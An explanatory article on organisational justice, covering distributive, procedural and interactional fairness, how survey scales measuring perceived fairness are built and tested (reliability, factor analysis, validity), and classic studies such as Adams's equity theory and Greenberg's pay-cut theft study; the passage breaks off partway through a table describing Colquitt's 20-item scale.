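# Organisational justice scales and the measurement of perceived fairness, from workplaces to algorithms

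## What is organisational justice, and how can a survey measure it?

Organisational justice is people's perception of how fairly an organisation makes decisions about them and treats them. Psychologists and management researchers have studied it since the 1960s, at first mainly through pay and later through appraisals, promotions, recruitment and redundancies. They usually measure it with a questionnaire in which employees mark how far they agree with statements about a decision. More recently, researchers have reworded these statements to cover algorithmic decisions, in which a computer system wholly or partly decides something about a person.

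The term "organisational justice" is usually credited to Jerald Greenberg, an American management scholar. Greenberg (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Organizational Justice Theories*, used it as a collective label for theories from psychology, sociology and law. None of them dealt exclusively with organisations, but scholars were already using them to explain behaviour at work. However, Fortin, in *Perspectives on Organisational Justice*, traces the phrase to French, who used it in 1964 for fairness issues in personnel management generally, and credits Greenberg with first applying it specifically to perceptions of fairness.

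### Perceived and actual fairness

A philosopher who wants to know whether a pay system is just compares it with some standard of justice. But people often cannot agree on the standard, as Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001) observe in *Justice at the Millennium*, their review of 183 studies. Aristotle had already noticed that democrats and oligarchs favour different ones. Organisational researchers avoid having to settle what fairness really requires by treating justice as a matter of perception. Colquitt and colleagues count an act as just if most people perceive it to be so, which can be established by empirical research. For Fortin, an act is just because someone perceives it to be just. The two definitions can give different results when a workforce is divided, since under Fortin's the same decision can be just for one employee and unjust for another.

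A survey of perceived fairness can be misleading about actual fairness. Suppose a promotion panel marks down anyone who has taken parental leave. The candidates cannot see this and may well rate the process as fair. A second panel applies sensible criteria with great care but explains nothing, and its candidates suspect favouritism. A survey would accurately record these opinions, and so would rank the first panel above the second even though the second treated people more fairly.

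Perceived fairness also differs from outcome favourability, which is how good the outcome is for the person judging it, whether or not it is fair. Colquitt (2012) writes in *Organizational Justice* that people judge both whether an event was good and whether it was fair, and that hundreds of studies have found these judgements to be distinct. Someone who misses a promotion can be disappointed and still think the better candidate got it. But people tend to see a procedure as fairer when the outcome favours them. A researcher therefore learns little about a selection process from finding that rejected candidates rate it lower than successful ones do.

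### The dimensions

Researchers separate several kinds of fairness judgement. Imagine a firm that turns down an accountant for promotion.

- **Distributive justice** is the perceived fairness of the outcome: does she think that, given her work and her rival's, the job should have been hers?
- **Procedural justice** is the perceived fairness of the process that led to the outcome: does she think the panel held every candidate to the same criteria and let her put her case?
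- **Interactional justice** is the perceived fairness of how people are treated and informed while a procedure is carried out: does she think her manager broke the news decently and gave her the real reason?

Her three answers may differ. For example, she might accept that her rival deserved the job but still object that the panel never read her file.

The dimensions entered the literature in the order above, and Greenberg later proposed dividing interactional justice in two. Interpersonal justice concerns politeness, dignity and respect. Informational justice concerns candid, reasonable and timely explanations. The division makes sense because a manager can be kind but evasive, or brusque but open. Colquitt and colleagues report that Greenberg also expected the two to have different effects. Sensitive treatment would mainly soften people's reaction to a bad outcome, while an explanation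 would mainly change how they see the procedure, since it gives them the information they need to assess it.

### From answers to a score

The accountant's sense of procedural justice is a construct, a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from answers to several questions. Lambert and Newman (2022), in *Construct Development and Validation in Three Practical Steps*, a guide for organisational researchers, set out the usual reasoning that the construct gives rise to the answers, so a researcher can infer the construct from them. Each question or statement in the survey is called an item.

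Measuring fairness with a single item, such as "The promotion process was fair", is risky. One employee may take "process" to mean the interview, another may take it to mean the whole year of appraisals before it, and a third may tick the wrong box. Such errors tend to cancel out over several items, which can also cover more of the construct. Lambert and Newman give the example of measuring job performance by quarterly sales alone. Sales partly reflect the wealth of the neighbourhood rather than the salesperson's work, and they leave out much of what doing the job well involves. Lambert and Newman treat three items per construct as the absolute minimum and cite a rule of thumb of four to six for a finished scale.

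For the accountant's procedural justice a researcher might write these four:

- The panel held all candidates to the same criteria.
- The panel's decision was free of personal bias.
- The panel had accurate information about my work.
- I had a way to appeal against the decision.

Each item covers one justice rule, a standard that people use to judge fairness, and expresses a single idea. Lambert and Newman give "Do you like cake and ice cream?" as an example of a question that combines two ideas. It is awkward to answer for anyone who likes only one of the two foods. "The panel was consistent and unbiased" would have the same problem.

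Respondents answer on an agreement scale with numbered options, for example from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Scales with five, seven or nine points are common, and labelling every point rather than just the two ends can make the answers more consistent. Some researchers also include items worded in the opposite direction. The University of Virginia Library's *Using and Interpreting Cronbach's Alpha* gives an example from an American election survey, in which a set of items on belief in equality includes the statement that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights. Before combining the answers, the researcher reverses the scores on such items, which on a five-point scale means subtracting each answer from 6.

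The score is normally the average of a respondent's answers. If the accountant answers 4, 2, 3 and 1, she scores 10 / 4 = 2.5. A colleague who answers 2, 3, 2 and 3 also scores 2.5, though the accountant's main grievance is the missing appeal and the colleague is mildly unhappy about everything. Averaging gives every item the same weight, even if some matter more to the respondent than others.

A survey can also ask directly about overall fairness, a single global judgement of how fair a decision, person or organisation is. Respondents then combine the different aspects of fairness themselves, so the researcher does not have to guess which ones matter to them. Lambert and Newman disagree about how broad the items should be. Lambert thinks items should be as broad or as narrow as the construct under analysis, while Newman thinks narrow items, once combined, can also support conclusions about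 a broad construct.

### Reliability

Averaging makes sense only if the items hang together. Reliability is how consistently the items of a scale measure the same thing, and researchers mostly report it as Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form,

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. A correlation of 0 means that answers to one item are no help in predicting answers to the other, and a correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect step.

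For four items with an average correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 4 × 0.5 = 2, the denominator is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and alpha is 2 / 2.5 = 0.80.

Alpha can be calculated from the correlations between the four items. If the items are rescaled so that each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, their correlations form a four-by-four table. The four diagonal cells, where each item is paired with itself, contain 1, and the other twelve contain 0.5 on average. The table adds up to 4 + 6 = 10, which is the variance of the total score. If the diagonal cells also contained 0.5, so that only what the items share was left, the table would add up to 16 × 0.5 = 8. Alpha is the second sum divided by the first, 8 / 10 = 0.8. This means that roughly four fifths of the variation in people's total scores reflects what the items have in common, and the rest is noise.

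Many researchers treat a coefficient alpha of 0.70 as a pass mark. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, thought this careless, because alpha rises with the number of items. A three-item scale needs an average correlation of 0.57 between items to reach an alpha of 0.80, whereas a ten-item scale needs only 0.28. A long scale can therefore have a respectable alpha even if its items are only loosely related. An alpha above about 0.95 may just mean that the researcher has asked the same question several times.

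A high alpha also does not show that the items measure only one thing. Cortina compares two sets of four items. In the first, every pair correlates at 0.30. In the second, items 1 and 2 correlate at 0.70, items 3 and 4 correlate at 0.70, and every other pair correlates at 0.10. The average correlation is 0.30 in both sets, so alpha is 0.63 in both, yet the second set contains two pairs of items on different subjects. The same problem can occur at higher values of alpha. Cortina cites a simulation by Green and colleagues in which ten items reflected five separate factors and a third of the correlations were zero, yet alpha was 0.81. A researcher who averaged two items on politeness with two on explanations could therefore get an acceptable alpha while combining two constructs.

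### Factor analysis and validity

Factor analysis is the standard way to look for such blends. It tests how many separate constructs explain the correlations among items. The researcher assumes that one or more unseen factors influence the answers and estimates a loading for each item, a number for how strongly the item reflects its factor. If two items have only one factor in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings.

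Cortina's second set fails this test for a single factor. With one factor, the correlation of items 1 and 2 times that of items 3 and 4 should equal the product of all four loadings, and so should the correlation of items 1 and 3 times that of items 2 and 4. But the first result is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 and the second is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so no set of loadings can satisfy both. A model with two factors fits these correlations easily.

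Real data are messier, so researchers check how closely a set of factors reproduces the correlations. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states beforehand which items belong to which factor and then tests that grouping. In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher derives the groupings from the data. Lambert and Newman strongly prefer to begin with confirmatory analysis. They say that starting with exploratory analysis is close to admitting that one did not know what one was trying to measure.

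In an early study by Greenberg, which Colquitt describes, managers recalled a particularly fair or unfair performance evaluation and wrote down the most important reason they saw it that way. Other managers sorted the reasons into categories, and a further group rated how much each category mattered. The ratings fell into two factors, so the distinction between procedural and distributive justice appeared in managers' own reasons. The procedural factor covered consistent standards and the chance to give input and challenge the evaluation. The distributive factor covered whether the rating reflected performance and whether it led to a recommendation for a raise or promotion. Because the ratings measured importance, the study is better evidence about how managers classify the sources of fairness than about how they experience a particular decision.

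Even a reliable scale with a single clear factor may measure the wrong thing. The University of Virginia Library gives the example of measuring people's belief in equality by their height, which would produce consistent but useless readings. Validity is the degree to which a scale measures the construct it is meant to measure, and researchers look for several kinds of evidence for it.

A scale has content validity if its items represent the construct as defined. Four procedural justice items that all dealt with appeals would have poor content validity, however high their alpha. Researchers often check content validity by giving judges the items and a set of definitions and seeing whether they match each item to the right one.

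Discriminant validity means that scales for different constructs do not correlate so strongly that they seem to measure the same thing. Lambert and Newman suggest, as a rough rule, that the factors for two distinct constructs should correlate below 0.7. Justice researchers have reason to worry about this, since Colquitt and colleagues cite a survey of American federal employees in which procedural and distributive scores correlated at 0.72.

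Predictive validity is the extent to which scores predict the other things they should. Folger and Konovsky asked employees of a manufacturing plant about their latest pay rise. Procedural justice better predicted commitment to the organisation and trust in the supervisor, while distributive justice better predicted satisfaction with pay. This result also supports treating the two as separate constructs, since two measures of one construct should predict the same things about equally well. "Predict" is meant only in the statistical sense here. The same survey supplied both the fairness ratings and the attitudes, and an employee in a good mood could easily have rated everything higher.

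Lambert and Newman regard validity as a property of a particular use of a scale with a particular sample, so this evidence does not establish a scale's validity for every use. They want researchers to repeat the content checks when they change the wording. Suppose the accountant's firm had used software to rank the candidates and the panel had followed the ranking. She would then have faced an algorithmic decision, and an item about the panel's personal bias would no longer fit what happened to her. A researcher could easily replace "the panel" with "the software", but would have to show that the new item measures what the old one did.

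## What makes an outcome, a procedure or a treatment seem fair?

The four items about the accountant's promotion each expressed a justice rule. These rules come from theories that psychologists, lawyers and management scholars developed between the 1960s and the 1980s. Research on outcomes began with pay, research on procedures with legal disputes, and research on personal treatment with job recruitment.

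### Outcomes

J. Stacy Adams, a psychologist at General Electric, developed the most influential theory of fair pay. Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, argued that employees compare what they give to a job and get from it with what someone else, usually a co-worker, gives and gets. Adams (1965), in *Inequity in Social Exchange*, turned this comparison into a formula. A person feels that an exchange is equitable when

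Oₚ / Iₚ = Oₐ / Iₐ

where O stands for outcomes (what someone receives), I stands for inputs (what someone contributes), p is the person making the judgement and a is the other person.

Suppose Ana works 40 hours a week for £800 and Ben works 30 hours for £600. Both get £20 an hour, so their ratios of pay to hours match. The firm then raises Ben's pay to £750, which is £25 an hour. Ana's ratio is now lower, and on Adams's theory she will feel underpaid, even though her own pay has not changed, and will want to do something about it. She could ask for £1,000 or cut her hours to 32, either of which would bring her to £25 an hour. She could also decide that Ben's work is harder than she thought, compare herself with somebody else, or leave.

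Adams expected overpaid people like Ben, whose ratio is now too high, to feel uncomfortable as well. In one of Adams's experiments testing this, students worked as interviewers for an hourly wage, and the experimenters told some of them that they were not qualified for the rate. Those students conducted more interviews per hour. They may have been trying to earn the money, but they may also have wanted to prove that they were qualified or to keep the job. Adams expected people to tolerate overpayment more easily than underpayment, because they can attribute some of it to luck. *Inequity in Social Exchange* cites observations by Elliott Jaques, who studied pay differentials in Britain. Workers paid 10% less than the equitable rate had an active sense of grievance, while those paid 10 to 15% more felt that they were getting preferential treatment and were uneasy about it.

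Pay and hours are easy to measure, but Adams's inputs also include education, skill, seniority and effort, and his outcomes include status, interesting work and perks such as a reserved parking space. People weight these differently, and only their own perceptions enter the formula. In one of Adams's examples, bank clerks born in Paris worked beside clerks from the provinces, doing the same work for the same wages. The Parisians were dissatisfied because they thought a Parisian upbringing deserved extra pay. The bank knew where its clerks came from but did not think it relevant. Local custom also affects what people count. In the Japanese factories Adams describes, pay depended largely on age, education, length of service and family size, and hardly at all on productivity. The theory describes how people compare, but predicting whether a particular employee will feel cheated requires finding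 out what that employee counts as an input or outcome.

The formula also goes wrong when outcomes are negative, although Adams allowed for outcomes such as monotony and poor working conditions. Suppose two people both have a net outcome of −10, the first after contributing 5 and the second after contributing 10. Their ratios are −2 and −1, so the formula ranks the second person as better treated, even though they contributed twice as much for the same result.

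Equity is only one of the rules people use to divide things. In the mid-1970s, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Gerald Leventhal each argued that the fair rule depends on what the group is trying to achieve. Equity suits a group that wants to encourage productive work. As Colquitt summarises their view, people can see equal shares as fair when the aim is group harmony, and shares according to need as fair when the aim is personal welfare.

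The three rules can give very different results. Suppose a team of three earns a £3,000 bonus for a project. Ana worked 50 hours on it, Ben 30 and Carla 20. Ben has an unpaid medical bill of £500 and Carla has one of £2,500.

| | Equity (by hours worked) | Equality | Need (by unpaid bills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £1,500 | £1,000 | £0 |
| Ben | £900 | £1,000 | £500 |
| Carla | £600 | £1,000 | £2,500 |

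Most firms combine rules of equity, equality and need. They may pay commission according to sales, give everyone the same number of days' holiday, and grant compassionate leave to whoever needs it. Researchers usually treat equity as the normal rule at work, but Colquitt defines distributive justice more broadly, as the degree to which a decision follows the appropriate rule for its context. This definition leaves open who decides what is appropriate. It also causes a problem for questionnaires, because an item such as "My bonus reflects the work I put in" measures only equity. If a team divided its bonus by need, a member could truthfully disagree with the item and still think the division fair.

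### Procedures

Adams's theory covers who gets what, but not how people decide it. John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, studied the second question in a series of experiments on legal disputes, which they brought together in a 1975 book.

In one experiment, American students played rival companies in a business game, and one side was accused of spying on the other. Some students then had an adversarial hearing, modelled on American courts, in which each side had its own lawyer. Others had an inquisitorial hearing, closer to the practice of some courts in continental Europe, in which a single investigator gathered the evidence and presented it to the judge. The researchers had fixed the verdicts in advance, so they could compare winners and losers under each procedure. Students thought the adversarial hearing fairer, whether they won or lost. This may not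 simply reflect a preference for the kind of trial they grew up with, because when Allan Lind, a psychologist, and colleagues ran a similar comparison in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany, participants in all four countries preferred the adversarial procedure.

Thibaut and Walker explained the preference by separating two kinds of control. Process control is the chance to choose evidence and put one's case, and decision control is influence over the result. In arbitration, the two sides have process control, but the arbitrator decides. In mediation they also have decision control, because nothing happens until both agree. In the inquisitorial hearing they had little of either. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people in a serious conflict, who cannot agree on their own, will often give up decision control to a neutral third party as long as they keep process control. Later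 researchers usually call this chance to speak "voice".

The value of voice depends partly on who else has it. In one later experiment, participants reacted most negatively when a procedure gave another participant a chance to speak but denied it to them, and less negatively when no one could speak.

Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, moved the study of procedures from courtrooms to the allocation of rewards in general. Leventhal objected that equity theory recognised only one standard of fairness, ignored the procedures behind a distribution, and exaggerated how much people care about fairness compared with their other concerns. To fill the gap on procedures, Leventhal proposed six rules:

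- Consistency: the procedure is the same for different people and over time. A university breaks this rule if it lets one applicant resubmit a weak essay and refuses another.
- Bias suppression: decision-makers keep their own interests and prejudices out of the decision. A manager who sits on the panel that is considering her brother's application breaks it.
- Accuracy: the decision rests on good information. An appraisal that blames an employee for a colleague's missed deadline does not.
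- Correctability: someone can change a wrong decision. A tenant whom a landlord has rejected because of a credit report containing an error needs a way to have the decision reversed.
- Representation: the procedure reflects the concerns and values of the groups it affects. A hospital that redesigns its night shifts after consulting only the day staff breaks this rule.
- Ethicality: the procedure is compatible with people's moral standards. An employer who reads job applicants' private messages breaks it even if the information is accurate.

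Representation overlaps with process control, because consulting people is the usual way to find out what concerns them. The rules can also conflict. A firm that gives every candidate the same 20-minute interview is consistent, but it may learn too little about a candidate with an unusual career. Leventhal expected people to weight the rules differently in different situations. In Colquitt's account, Maureen Ambrose and Carol Kulik later suggested that people judge a decision by how well it matches their rough mental prototype of a just decision, in which some rules are more central than others.

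People who regard a procedure as fair tend to view its outcome more favourably. The psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues named this the fair process effect in 1979. An accountant who misses a promotion should accept the result more readily if she thinks that the panel heard her out and used sound criteria. Procedures appear to affect people's reactions more when the outcome is bad than when it is good, as Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld found in a 1996 review of the research.

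One explanation is that people often have little other evidence of fairness. According to fairness heuristic theory, as Colquitt describes it, newcomers to an organisation need to decide quickly whether to cooperate with the people in charge. They form a general impression of fairness from whatever evidence arrives first or is easiest to interpret, and then judge later events by that impression. Employees often experience the procedure before they know the outcome, and they may never learn what their colleagues received. The accountant knows whether the panel let her speak, but she cannot easily tell whether her rival's work was better.

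Because of the fair process effect, a firm that has already chosen whom to make redundant could hold a consultation and gain acceptance for its decision without changing it. But Folger also observed a frustration effect, in which people who have a say but fail to change the outcome become more resentful than people who have no say, particularly if they suspect that the consultation was a sham.

### Treatment

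The management scholars Robert Bies and Joseph Moag noticed that job candidates complained about things that neither equity nor Leventhal's rules captured well. They distinguished the decision itself, the procedure, and the personal interaction in which someone carries out the procedure. A company may choose the right candidate by a sound method and still have a recruiter who lies to candidates or insults them. In 1986 Bies and Moag introduced the term interactional justice for the fairness of this interaction and gave four criteria for it.

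Justification means explaining a decision, for example by telling a rejected applicant which requirement she did not meet. Truthfulness means being candid, so a recruiter should not advertise a post that the company has already promised to an internal candidate. Respect means being polite, for example by apologising to an applicant after keeping her waiting for an hour. Propriety means avoiding inappropriate remarks and questions, such as asking a woman whether she plans to have children.

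*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) provides the best-known evidence that such things affect behaviour. An American manufacturer had lost two large contracts and cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants instead of laying people off. Greenberg helped the company announce the cut in two ways, choosing at random which plant received which.

At Plant A, the company president spoke to the staff for about 90 minutes. The president showed charts of the company's cash flow, explained that the pay cut would avoid redundancies and apply to everyone, repeatedly expressed regret and spent about an hour answering questions. At Plant B, a vice president held a meeting of about 15 minutes, mentioned the lost contracts, made no apology and took one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. Plant C did not need a pay cut and was the comparison. Greenberg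 later showed recordings of the two meetings to 112 students, and virtually all of them agreed that the speaker at Plant A had given more information and shown more remorse.

Greenberg measured theft by the company's figures for "shrinkage", the percentage of stock that waste, sales, normal use and depreciation could not explain. Staff from headquarters who did not know the hypotheses took the inventory every week. Before the cut, theft rates at the three plants did not differ significantly. They then diverged:

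| | Plant A: full, caring explanation | Plant B: brief explanation | Plant C: no pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft rate during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Perceived pay equity before the cut (range 20–90) | 61.2 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| Perceived pay equity during the cut | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |

All three differences in theft were statistically significant, and theft returned to its earlier level when normal pay resumed. The 12 people who resigned at Plant B made up 23% of its remaining workforce. Adams's theory explains much of this, since stealing raises a worker's outcomes and resigning ends the exchange.

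At Plant A, staff rated their pay about as fair during the cut as before it, yet theft there still rose. Something other than a sense of inequity, perhaps a shortage of money, must have contributed. Greenberg could not check whether the people who felt underpaid were the ones who stole, because the company had only plant-wide figures for theft. The ratings at Plant B also leave out the people who resigned, who may have been the angriest.

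Another weakness is that the study covered only three plants, and random assignment cannot even out the differences between two of them, such as local attitudes to stealing. Plant A's staff also got more information, more sympathy, a longer meeting and a more senior speaker, so the study cannot show which of these mattered. Greenberg told the Los Angeles Times (*Study Ties Unexplained Pay Cuts to Thefts*) that employers should explain cuts in a way that is both "socially sensitive" and "highly informative", but the pay-cut study supports only the combination.

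Greenberg (1993), in *Stealing in the Name of Justice*, tested the effects of information and sensitivity separately in a laboratory. Students did a clerical task and then heard that they would receive less than the promised rate. The experimenter independently varied how much sound information the students got about the reason and how much concern they received, then left them alone to take their pay from money on the desk. Underpaid students took more than their due, but they took less when they got better information or more sensitive treatment, and least when they got both. Random assignment of individuals makes this much stronger evidence about cause than the plant study, although taking a little extra money from an experimenter is a milder act than stealing from an employer.

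Explanations and courtesy may not be the main influence on theft when employees have not just learned of a pay cut. *Correlates of Employee Theft* describes a survey of employees at 18 fast-food restaurants where theft was a problem. Perceived procedural justice and employees' views on how deviant stealing was helped to explain how much theft they had observed, but distributive and interactional justice did not. The survey recorded theft that employees noticed, so staff who thought their workplace badly run may also have been readier to see or report it.

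In a separate chapter, also published in 1993, Greenberg proposed splitting interactional justice into an interpersonal part, covering respect and propriety, and an informational part, covering justification and truthfulness. Greenberg based the split on two distinctions: whether a judgement concerns the outcome or the procedure, and whether its source is the structure of the decision or the behaviour of the people involved. Interpersonal justice is then the social side of distributive justice, and informational justice is the social side of procedural justice, which fits the different effects Greenberg expected them to have. In this scheme the two do not form a third kind of justice, although later researchers have generally treated them as separate dimensions.

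### Why do people care about procedures?

In Thibaut and Walker's instrumental model, a fair procedure helps people get what they want. People who can present evidence have some influence over the verdict, and people who deal repeatedly with a fair authority can expect to do reasonably well in the long term, even if they lose a particular case.

In the relational model of the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, first published in 1988 as the "group-value model", people also look to procedures for signs of their standing in a group. They take it as a sign that they are valued members when an authority listens and is polite, and as a sign that they are not when it brushes them aside. In a later version, Tyler identified three signs: whether the authority is neutral, whether it can be trusted to mean well, and whether it recognises people's status.

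On the instrumental model, voice that cannot change anything should be worthless, while on the relational model it should still make a procedure seem fairer. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with students who had to meet a target on a work task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, as the instrumental model implies. But those who spoke too late to have any influence still thought it fairer than those who had no chance to speak did, which is hard to explain with the instrumental model. Students' sense of control accounted for some but not all of the effect of voice.

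Tyler found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, among Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Neutrality, trust and standing each helped to explain how fair people thought the procedure was, even after Tyler allowed for how much control they felt they had.

Studies of workplaces and appraisals have produced less consistent results. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* surveyed 157 production workers about how their organisation set budgets. Voice was associated with procedural justice through the control it gave workers, and the study did not confirm any additional benefit from expressing views in itself. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) suggests that there is such a benefit. In two studies, participants appraised their own written work after researchers promised them different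 degrees of influence over the evaluation. Those who placed more value on the chance to speak also gave higher ratings of justice.

Neither result is decisive. A survey of 157 people can easily miss a modest effect, and participants in the self-appraisal studies reported both their appreciation and their sense of justice, so a generally contented person would score high on both. The dominant motive may also depend on the circumstances. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000), which reports two laboratory studies, starts from the view that voice works through both routes and finds that people's motivation to speak up varied with the characteristics of the authority hearing their grievance. People may well think mainly about influence when a budget is at stake and more about respect when a teacher is assessing their essay.

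In both models, people care about fairness because it benefits them, by bringing either better outcomes or a sense of belonging. Neither model explains well why people object to the unfair treatment of strangers. Folger and others later proposed the deontic model, which adds that people value justice as a moral obligation. In support, Colquitt cites experiments by Turillo and colleagues in which people gave up some of their own money to punish someone who had treated a third party unfairly.

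### Is interactional justice a separate type?

The relational model makes it hard to separate procedures from personal treatment. If people judge a procedure partly by whether it shows them respect, then respect seems to be part of what makes a procedure fair. Bies took a similar view for a time. His chapters with Folger (1989) and Tyler (1990) seem to treat interactional justice more as the human side of procedural justice than as a third type, covering both how managers apply the rules and how politely they speak.

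Scale-writers therefore sorted the same ideas in opposite ways. Colquitt notes that Folger and Konovsky, in their survey about pay rises, included respect and explanation among their procedural items. Robert Moorman, who surveyed employees in the paint and coatings industry in 1991, put bias suppression and the chance to be heard among the interactional items, because these described the supervisor. Moorman found that interactional justice was distinct from procedural justice and better at predicting citizenship behaviour, meaning help that employees give beyond their formal duties. But other researchers who used his scale sometimes found the two scores so highly correlated that they merged them, as one would expect if items on both sides drew on the same rules. Colquitt later wrote items that kept the criteria separate and used factor analysis to test the four-part split.

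The dispute is about whether a rule's content or its source defines the type of justice. If content defines it, interactional justice is about respect and honesty, whoever is responsible. If source defines it, interactional justice is about the supervisor and procedural justice is about the organisation. The two definitions agree when a rude manager applies a well-designed company policy, but differ when a courteous manager plays favourites or head office sends a cold, misleading dismissal letter.

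The distinction matters for the agent-system model, a popular claim that people use interactional justice to judge their supervisor and procedural justice to judge the organisation. If so, an employee whose manager is rude should lose trust in the manager, while one who meets a badly designed promotion system should become less committed to the firm. The claim draws on social exchange theory, which holds that people repay good treatment to whoever provided it.

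Researchers have usually measured procedural justice with items about the organisation and interactional justice with items about a supervisor, so a result that fits the agent-system model could reflect either the type of justice or its source. To separate the two, several researchers have asked about both types for both sources. Colquitt compared the correlations from three such studies to check whether justice from one source was more closely related to helpful behaviour towards that source than towards the other. It was in 18 of 28 comparisons, where chance alone would give about 14. In all three studies, fair treatment by the supervisor predicted helpful behaviour towards the organisation better than fair treatment by the organisation did. This may be because employees see their supervisor as the organisation's representative, or because they know much more about how the supervisor behaves.

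In one of the three studies, Hui Liao and Deborah Rupp asked employees about both the interpersonal and the procedural justice of their organisation, so that the two measures had the same source. Interpersonal justice was the better predictor of commitment to the organisation, whereas the agent-system model implies that procedural justice should be.

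## How was the standard scale built and tested?

Until the end of the 1990s, most researchers who wanted to measure fairness at work wrote their own questions or adapted somebody else's, so two surveys of "procedural justice" could ask employees about quite different things. In 2001 Jason Colquitt, then at the University of Florida, published 20 items that followed the founding theories closely, and these have become the usual starting point for later work. Their design is best understood as a reaction to the earlier scales.

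### Scales before 2001

Distributive justice was the easiest dimension to measure, because equity theory had already suggested what to ask. The sociologists James Price and Charles Mueller published a six-item index in 1986, and *Relationship Between Organizational Justice and Organizational Citizenship Behaviors* (Moorman, 1991) used it in the survey of the paint and coatings industry. Each item asks employees whether their rewards are fair given something they bring to the job, such as effort, experience or responsibility. Studies before Moorman's had reported reliabilities above 0.90 and found the index distinct from job satisfaction and commitment.

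Procedural justice was harder to measure because there were more rules to cover and less agreement about where they belonged. In *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, Folger and Konovsky (1989) wrote 26 items about how supervisors had decided employees' latest pay rises. They gave the items to 217 people and grouped them using exploratory factor analysis. They kept four groups, labelled feedback, planning, recourse and observation, and averaged the items in each.

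The feedback group combines items on what the theories call truthfulness, voice and consistency. The strongest item is about whether the supervisor was honest and ethical. Others are about whether employees could put their side, whether the supervisor used consistent standards, and whether the supervisor was candid. Employees who scored their supervisor highly on feedback also trusted the supervisor more and were more committed to the company, but it is unclear from this result whether they valued being heard or being told the truth.

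Folger and Konovsky also found a fifth group of items, which asked about personal bias, irrelevant considerations and inappropriate behaviour. They dropped it because its reliability was low, meaning that the answers did not correlate well enough with one another. Their final measure of procedural justice therefore had no questions on bias suppression, one of Leventhal's six rules.

They noticed the same kind of problem in other people's work. An earlier survey of more than 2,000 federal employees had included, in its procedural measure, a question on whether the employee's last rating "was about what it ought to have been". That question is about the outcome, so a procedural scale that includes it will be closely related to distributive justice partly because it measures some of each.

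Moorman divided procedural justice into two scales. The formal procedures scale has seven items on whether the organisation has procedures designed to, for example, collect accurate information or allow appeals. The interactional justice scale has six items about the supervisor, including the two on voice and bias suppression mentioned earlier. Voice also appears on the formal scale, in an item about hearing the concerns of everyone affected, but bias appears only on the interactional scale.

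Two misplaced items can substantially raise the correlation between two scores. If procedural and interactional justice really correlate at 0.50, but two of the six interactional items in fact measure procedural justice, the interactional score will correlate with procedural justice at about 0.76, ignoring measurement error. The two scores in Moorman's survey correlated at 0.64, and some of that may come from the choice of items.

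The misplaced items also affect Moorman's best-known finding, that interactional justice predicted four of the five kinds of citizenship behaviour measured, while formal procedures predicted none directly. If voice and bias suppression belong to procedural justice, then procedural justice may explain some of the effect. Moorman also pointed out that the formal items mostly measure whether fair procedures exist. An employee who knows that her company has an appeals process, but that nobody has ever won an appeal, would score the company highly on the formal scale, and that score could easily have little to do with how helpful she was.

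Both of Moorman's procedural scales had weak content validity, but alpha alone would not have shown this because their reliabilities were above 0.90.

A second scale co-written by Moorman also became popular. Niehoff and Moorman (1993), in *Justice as a Mediator of the Relationship Between Methods of Monitoring*, studied how leaders' monitoring of their staff affected perceptions of fairness and citizenship behaviour. Their 20-item questionnaire has 5 distributive, 6 procedural and 9 interactional items. Rasul and Masood (2022), in *Psychometric Testing of Urdu Version of Organizational Justice Scale*, report reliabilities of 0.74, 0.85 and 0.92 for the three parts. Some items, such as "My work schedule is fair", measure the fairness of a general feature of the job, so they suit studies of overall working conditions better than studies of one particular decision.

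Rasul and Masood translated this scale and gave it to 546 public service employees in Pakistan. Correlations between the three dimensions ranged from 0.67 to 0.88. At 0.88, employees who rate their employer highly on one dimension usually rate it highly on the other, so the two dimensions are hard to distinguish.

### Two ways to repair the problem

By the late 1990s, according to Colquitt, several scales claimed to measure one type of justice but used items about another. Colquitt and colleagues report that some researchers measured only process control and called it procedural justice, while others did the same with Leventhal's rules. At least six studies, including Folger and Konovsky's, combined process control or Leventhal's rules with interactional items in a single score. Readers of those six studies could learn that "procedural justice" predicted an outcome, but not which part of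 it did.

One possible remedy was to pool the existing items and see how they grouped. McGonigle (1999) did this in a Virginia Tech doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Development of a Global Measure of Organizational Justice*. McGonigle gathered items mainly from published research, kept 48 with acceptable statistical properties and tested four theories of how they should group. None of the four adequately described the respondents' answers.

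Greenberg's four dimensions did fit the data once McGonigle added a general factor that influenced every item. A model with one factor for justice, one for injustice and a general factor also fit. An exploratory analysis instead produced factors for systemic justice, distributive justice and distributive injustice. The separate factors for injustice may reflect wording more than fairness, since people often answer negatively phrased statements differently from positive ones, and some misread them. The items also grouped differently across contexts such as recruitment and appraisal. McGonigle concluded that a general measure would be difficult to develop and offered guidelines for writing new measures instead.

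Colquitt wrote each item from the work that first proposed the fairness rule it measured, rather than drawing on existing scales. If those scales had mixed the dimensions, a pool of their items would contain the same mixtures, and factor analysis could not separate them.

### The 20 items

The items cover the rules that the previous section described:

| Dimension | Items | Rules covered | Example |
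|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 7 | Process control, decision control, consistency, bias suppression, accuracy, correctability, ethicality | "Have those procedures been applied consistently?" |
| Distributive | 4 | Equity | "Is your (outcome) justified, given your performance?" |
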